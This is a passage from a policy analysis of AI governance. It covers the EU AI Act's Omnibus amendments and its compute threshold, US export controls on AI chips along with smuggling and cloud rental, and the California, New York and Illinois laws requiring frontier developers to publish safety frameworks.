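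The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies must take steps to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Machinery moved to a separate law, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people. Medium-sized companies can now use some of the simpler paperwork that the Act had allowed for small ones.

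The amendments also strengthened other parts of the law. They added the ban on AI for making sexual images without consent, and gave the AI Office sole authority over many products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. When investigating these products, the Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

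The postponement will have effects even after the new dates have passed, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version after the rules begin without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The delay gives companies sixteen more months to release exempt products that employers can come to depend on, which is the kind of entrenchment that early policy should prevent.

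### Evidence of effect

The Omnibus left the duties for frontier developers almost unchanged, but it is hard to show that these duties have affected how anyone builds a model. Their most likely effect is more disclosure. Stanford HAI found that several leading companies had stopped revealing what data they trained their models on, so they would probably not have published even a summary without a law. The summaries will take time to cover all models, because those released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

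It is harder to credit the Act with companies' safety tests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for testing their models for dangerous abilities before it entered into force. The Act may still make it harder for companies to abandon these commitments when competition gets fiercer, but that effect would be almost impossible to see from outside.

Labelling is a more visible case. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, and Gao reports that OpenAI has extended its two marking methods to audio. But OpenAI was marking images before the labelling duty applied, so the law probably sped up work the company had started.

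Critics of the Act often mention products that reached Europe late or not at all, but some well-known examples from 2024 had more to do with other laws. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld a model that could process images during a dispute over using Europeans' personal data. These cases are evidence that European regulation as a whole can delay products or keep them out, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for such models had not yet begun.

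The best-known estimate of the Act's cost was published in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. It forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's own cost study replied that the forecast misused their figures. The forecast was also based on the 2021 draft, and mainly on the high-risk rules, which now won't begin to apply until December 2027. Investors may have held back in anticipation, but Europe already attracted less venture capital than the United States for many other reasons, which makes the Act's effect hard to isolate. The same problem undermines most comparisons of internet law. No sound measurement of the Act's effect on investment exists yet.

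### How a compute threshold ages

The negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP when only a few models had crossed it. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The threshold was therefore close to the frontier and covered the kind of model that worried the negotiators.

Training runs have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was growing 4.6-fold a year, which would make the largest run almost a hundred times bigger after three years. Training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 46 times the compute set as the EU threshold.

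Epoch AI has identified 33 public models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the AI Office's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, there would be roughly three to nine models per person. Many of these models would be far behind the frontier. The 33 already include Inflection-2, a 2023 model that newer ones overtook long ago.

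Meanwhile, training methods have become about three times as efficient every year, according to an estimate cited by the Centre for Future Generations. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, one twenty-seventh as much. A fixed threshold therefore increasingly covers ordinary models and misses smaller ones whose abilities once required compute above the threshold.

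Companies can also improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer when someone asks it a question. This extra work, called inference compute, does not count towards the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers, though reasoning models do work this way. An ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The paper adds that a developer can stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones, and that the Act's exceptions for models used only inside a company widen this gap in coverage.

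The compute threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because the Act allows designation on other grounds. That is a useful safeguard, but the Commission would first have to decide that a protein model is general-purpose, and its guidelines refer to models that generate language.

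Officials also depend on developers to report their compute honestly, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a model had used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, or 1.5 × 10^25.

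The threshold still has an advantage over tests of ability, because a developer can work out a model's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. It also helps officials find the right companies, since about a dozen developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. It remains a fairly good way to decide which companies to question first, but it is much less useful for measuring how dangerous a particular model is.

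### Correcting the law

The Omnibus is a good test of how fast the EU can correct a mistake. It took about eight months from proposal to law, much less than the original Act, but it entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the deadline it postponed. Companies that had gambled on a delay were therefore better off than those that had already spent money preparing for August. The EU was slower to ban AI for making sexual images without consent. It adopted the Act without such a ban in June 2024, and the ban took effect two and a half years later, after these apps had spread widely.

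Defenders of the Act reply that the Commission can update many technical details without a new law. It can change the compute threshold, revise the criteria for systemic risk or add new high-risk uses through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Commission writes itself. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The negotiators included this power because they expected training methods to improve. The NIH was similarly able to relax its rules on gene splicing without going back to Congress.

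But the threshold changes only if the Commission uses this power. In October 2025, its research centre published six studies on classifying models, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

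Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would reduce the number of models covered for only a short time. Two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are estimated to be above 10^26, although several have no estimate. But Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. On that forecast, the higher threshold would by then cover roughly as many models as the lower one did in mid-2025. It would also exempt more of the smaller models that efficient training has made powerful. If the Commission raises the threshold, it would do better to revise the criteria based on abilities at the same time, but that requires evaluators who can measure those abilities.

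Delegated acts can also change only non-essential parts of the law. The Commission can use them to decide which models face the systemic-risk duties, but not to create a new kind of duty. For example, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again to make developers get clearance before releasing their most dangerous models.

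## US export controls on AI chips: steering through hardware

The United States has tried to limit how large a training run China can manage, whereas the European Union attaches duties to training runs according to their size. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. For most of that time, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims legal authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

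The main purpose of the controls was to keep the United States ahead of China, not to make AI safer. But they affect who can build large AI systems and how fast, so they are a good test of whether a government can steer AI.

### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy software, but somebody has to manufacture, ship and power every chip, and AI developers need many of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think the figure could reach millions by 2030. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips in ordinary freight, but a hundred thousand are harder to hide because they need a large power supply and rows of cooling towers that a satellite can photograph.

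Very few companies can make such chips. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each costs over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), and only a handful of companies have bought any. In 2018 American officials began urging the Netherlands to block sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019.

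The October 2022 rule extended this campaign to AI chips. Officials had been following research on scaling laws, which found that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. If that continued, a country without advanced chips would struggle to build advanced AI. The rule was early policy, issued less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the forecast behind it has held up well.

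Chip controls still have to be enforced after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip, detect when a third country re-exports it, and stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power. The rules themselves do not give officials these abilities.

### Rules that kept changing

The first version of the controls restricted only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the resulting A800 and H800. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee that officials understood this gap by December 2022 but did not close it until October 2023. Nvidia's total sales to China in the year before the fix exceeded $9 billion.

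The revised rule used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which lighter restrictions began. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the policy changed again, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

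In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other rivals could buy almost none. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it left the rule formally in place for another eighteen months.

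Policy on sales to China also reversed course. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but by then China had its own doubts and soon restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 a new rule let BIS consider H200 sales to China case by case, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts. By the 2023 measure, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20.

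Some controls became part of trade negotiations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began applying its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates too, but it suspended this rule in November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension to 10 January 2027.

In 2026 the government also used export law on AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter that required a licence for any foreign person, anywhere, to access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly determine users' nationalities, and some foreigners were working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. Export law can evidently stop a hosted model within days, but it is a crude way to restrict who uses one.

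### The Megaspeed affair and the defence bill

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies. On 8 December 2026, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported that the head of a Chinese electronics company that had worked with Megaspeed had been indicted.

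The case became a political scandal when it emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. On 3 December Jensen Huang told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but said Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a more useful question for policy when she asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

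*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the government's first policy response was a rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that can't import chips can get round the controls by renting time on chips in countries such as Malaysia. Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies there, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

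Congress is considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill. The table lists the three measures, with details from The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) and CFi.CN's *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026).

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and send some licensing decisions to Congress for review |
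| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to contain a mechanism that detects diversion |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match them |

On 9 December all three were in the House's final text, but Congress had not yet voted on it. BIS could still allow H200 sales case by case, because the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In 2025 Nvidia had led a successful campaign to strip a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's version of the bill. Callander warned about this kind of industry power, and it took a scandal to overcome it, much as it took the thalidomide disaster to change drug law.

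A statute would also make the policy harder to reverse. BIS can change its rules within weeks, which let it close loopholes but let two administrations change course repeatedly. Chipmakers in both countries had to plan factories years ahead without knowing which chips China would be able to buy.

### What changed in China

The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the rules, are the clearest evidence that the controls affected the technology, but the controls had a larger effect on how much computing power China has. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, then worked out which of its own chips Huawei would have had available to fill it.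 They estimated its computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the export controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because Nvidia also outsells every American rival by a wide margin. But Huawei cannot legally use TSMC's factories, and SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so Huawei cannot close the gap just by spending more.

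Even Huawei's existing output depended heavily on foreign manufacturing. By March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C combines two pieces of silicon, so the two models together used about 2.4 million pieces. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million pieces from TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. If most of them went into these chips, SMIC made only a small part of what Huawei sold.

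Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

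SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is much more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that China could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, and notes that some of Huawei's own factories are not under export controls. But China also needs that capacity for phones and other products, and a processor is of little use for AI without memory.

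Chinese developers have said the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. An executive at Tencent's cloud business said shortages could slow the adoption of AI, and in January 2026 eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported similar warnings from other technology leaders. A company that trails its rivals has a motive to blame chips, but a Chinese founder gains little at home by admitting that American sanctions work. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic firms had largely overcome the curbs, but his claim deserves more suspicion because Huawei sells the domestic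 alternative.

### What China might have had without controls

Any estimate of how much computing China would have had without the controls is rough. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million, or 9%. Before the US tightened the controls in October 2023, Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre sales. If China had kept that share of the world's chips, it would have had the equivalent of about 4.4 to 5.5 million H100s, more than twice what it had.

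An estimate based on electricity gives a similar answer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and about 111 worldwide, including 56 in the United States. If China's share of the chips matched its share of this capacity, it would have about 4.8 million. The two figures agree partly by luck, since many of these data centres do no AI work.

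The true figure could be well below or above this. American companies increased their AI spending much faster than Chinese ones after 2023, so China's share might have fallen anyway. TSMC could not have met everyone's demand, so some of China's extra chips would have left fewer for American buyers. But AI Frontiers argues that SMIC, with EUV machines and state money, would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, in which case China could have had far more than 5 million. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates differ fifteenfold even for China's actual data-centre capacity. Without the controls, China would almost certainly have had more chips than it has now, but estimates from slightly more to several times as many are defensible.

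### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling has made up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, is based on indictments and news reports of missing chips, with an allowance for undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. In the largest single case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment.

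Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until the new rule. The table sets these sources side by side.

| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production to the end of 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad | About 670,000 to 9 million |

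The last row comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which says the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put it at about a million. Their *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for cloud companies to identify their customers, because the government otherwise cannot know how people are getting round its rules.

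Smuggling on this scale shows that enforcement was poor, but the controls may still have had an effect. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times their normal price, so for many Chinese buyers the ban has worked like a heavy tax. Chips that arrive through brokers in small batches are also harder to combine into one large cluster, and buyers can't turn to Nvidia for help when they break. Enforcing the new rule on renting might reduce China's access to computing more than catching every smuggler would.

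### Efficiency and the lag between models

Export controls have affected China's best models much less than its hardware. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by only three to four months on measures from Epoch AI and Raschka, though these may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot study in advance. Open-weight models are also an imperfect proxy for Chinese models, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

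Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as the Centre for Future Generations' source estimated, making up for having one fourteenth of the computing power takes about 2.4 years of progress. A developer limited to a data centre like Horinger would then be more than two years behind one using all of Colossus 2. Chinese developers are not that far behind. They can rent or smuggle chips, learn from published research and get more out of the chips they have.

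DeepSeek is the best-known example of this efficiency. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that the first American rule had failed to cover. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls raised costs in China and also pushed Chinese developers towards such methods. The controls probably did both, but every AI company wants lower costs, and American developers with far more chips can copy any method that DeepSeek publishes.

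RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a good explanation for why Chinese models are close to American ones despite the large gap in hardware. China has enough chips for a few important training runs, but not enough to support many frontier companies, train many models at once or serve them to huge numbers of users. If so, comparing each country's best model understates the effect of the controls. The shortage should matter more as AI agents spread, because each one uses computing power for as long as it works. But AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. Idle chips in provincial data centres don't help DeepSeek, but they suggest that China caused some of its own shortage.

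### The incentive to build a domestic industry

Huang and other critics argue that the controls create the competitor they were meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's, whose software Epoch AI describes as buggy and poorly documented. Without Nvidia's chips, the company has to help Huawei improve that software. DeepSeek has released models that run on Huawei chips from launch, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

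Training is the harder test, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX reports that its newest chip beats the H200, but only on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

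China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and it set up a large state fund to do so in 2014. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours the controls, argues that Beijing will require purchases of domestic chips whatever Washington does, so any American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. China's restrictions on H20 imports in 2025 support this. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says that once the chips are in China, nobody outside the country can verify who uses them or for what.

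Both sides are partly right. The Chinese government could have subsidised Huawei without any American sanctions, but it would have struggled to make China's best AI developers choose an inferior product, and the controls gave Huawei those customers. Repeatedly reversing the controls was probably the worst policy for the US, because Chinese companies learned from each ban not to depend on Nvidia and could stock up on its chips whenever the rules were relaxed.

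### Whether the change was good

The controls steered AI by moving computing power away from China, and they probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat. Whether this was good depends on what one wants from AI. Fewer chips in China is a benefit in itself to someone who fears Chinese military use of AI, but a cost to a Chinese hospital that pays more for AI or to an American shareholder in Nvidia.

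The controls have mixed effects on safety. A smaller number of well-equipped developers should be easier to supervise, and a wide American lead could give American companies time to test their models. But the chip shortage may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, because a company without enough chips to serve the world can still win users by letting them run its model on their own hardware. If so, the controls contributed to releases that nobody can undo. The evidence for this is weak, since Meta had plenty of chips and published its weights anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes the firmer point that chip controls may delay future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

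Others object that the controls feed an arms race. When the United States openly tries to keep China behind, Chinese leaders have more reason to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and American officials can then cite China's efforts as a reason to hurry. Beijing denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. If he is right, American policy could push China into a race it had not planned to enter.

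But DeepSeek's stated goal is general intelligence, whatever the Chinese government wants, and American companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry. The controls have probably made the rivalry more hostile without causing it. Washington could also offer to relax them in return for Chinese commitments in an agreement on the pace of AI. So far it has used them in bargaining over trade.

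### Do safety rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that any rule that slows American companies will let China overtake them. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri rejects the three assumptions this argument depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that being first without such rules makes a country safer.

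On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that disappears within a year. This is persuasive for ordinary competition, where a few months' lead means a few months' extra sales. It is weaker if AI systems soon do most of the research on their successors, because a short lead at that point might grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's evidence is also about models, and the American lead in chips is much larger and has lasted longer, so it can offset the burden of modest safety rules on American developers. Someone who believes that the controls work therefore has less reason to fear that such rules will let China win.

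On the second, Abiri claims that good regulation often helps innovation and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. That goes too far, since both companies also had large subsidies and very determined founders. A review he cites, by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, supports the more modest claim that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. For AI, the burden depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time. A rule that held back every new American model for two months would use up about two-thirds of a three-month lead, at least in publicly available models. Companies could reduce the delay by testing during development, and a government could apply it only to models with dangerous abilities.

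Abiri's third reply is the strongest. If an American company trains a model that can help design a biological weapon and fails to protect it, China or a terrorist group can steal the weights without having to win any race. In that case, rules on security and testing protect the American lead. A government can also require them without waiting for Beijing, because they reduce a danger at home either way. The value of rules that mainly slow the most capable models depends much more on what Chinese developers do.

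## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: starting with disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. California's legislature settled for SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

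California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. That year, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so the bill was early policy even by a strict definition.

According to the committee's later summary (2025), SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated the definition of a covered model. Companies renting out large computing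 clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model did serious damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did many investors. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho calls unusual for a state bill (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

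Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He also wanted a law based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The objection about size was probably not the deciding one, because Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The bigger difference between the bills is that SB 1047 prohibited developers from doing certain things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the most controversial provisions of SB 1047 that the later law left out, including the duties before training and the shutdown requirement. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible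 and a barrier to publishing weights, though the final version applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

### What the expert report changed

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a working group. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check what they disclose. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid the evidence. AI companies similarly know more about their models than anyone else does.

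Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. In July 2025 the bill still contained much of the verification, including yearly outside audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to give the auditing profession time to grow. By September legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and taken away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They had also narrowed several categories of reportable incident to include only incidents that actually cause harm.

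The committee said these changes responded to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed even the narrowed bill, and three other business groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic, labour unions and AI safety groups supported it. The report therefore shifted the debate from restricting releases to requiring disclosure, but industry lobbying led to the removal of much of the checking that the report had recommended.

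California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The FLOP count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results and protects its model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or evades human control.

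With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These internal summaries matter because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it to the public.

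Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no level of safety. This turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, although the company still writes the commitment, can make it too vague to break easily, and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released.

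### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it close to SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later praised the final version for matching California's rules instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws. The next table compares the two laws with the bill Newsom vetoed.

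| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue at which full duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
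| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None |

These fines are small for the companies concerned. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.002% of it for the worst single violation of SB 53, while the EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3%. The threat of bad publicity or a court case probably matters more.

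Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles the other two laws but adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first for any state. These audits were the main safeguard that California had dropped, and they start two years earlier than California had planned. The Illinois law is the first sign that states may tighten these laws over time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states "laboratories of democracy" but warns that they still disagree on key definitions, and that such details have often held up legislation.

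### What the laws have changed so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to judge. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before it passed, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made publication compulsory and gave outsiders a standard to hold companies to.

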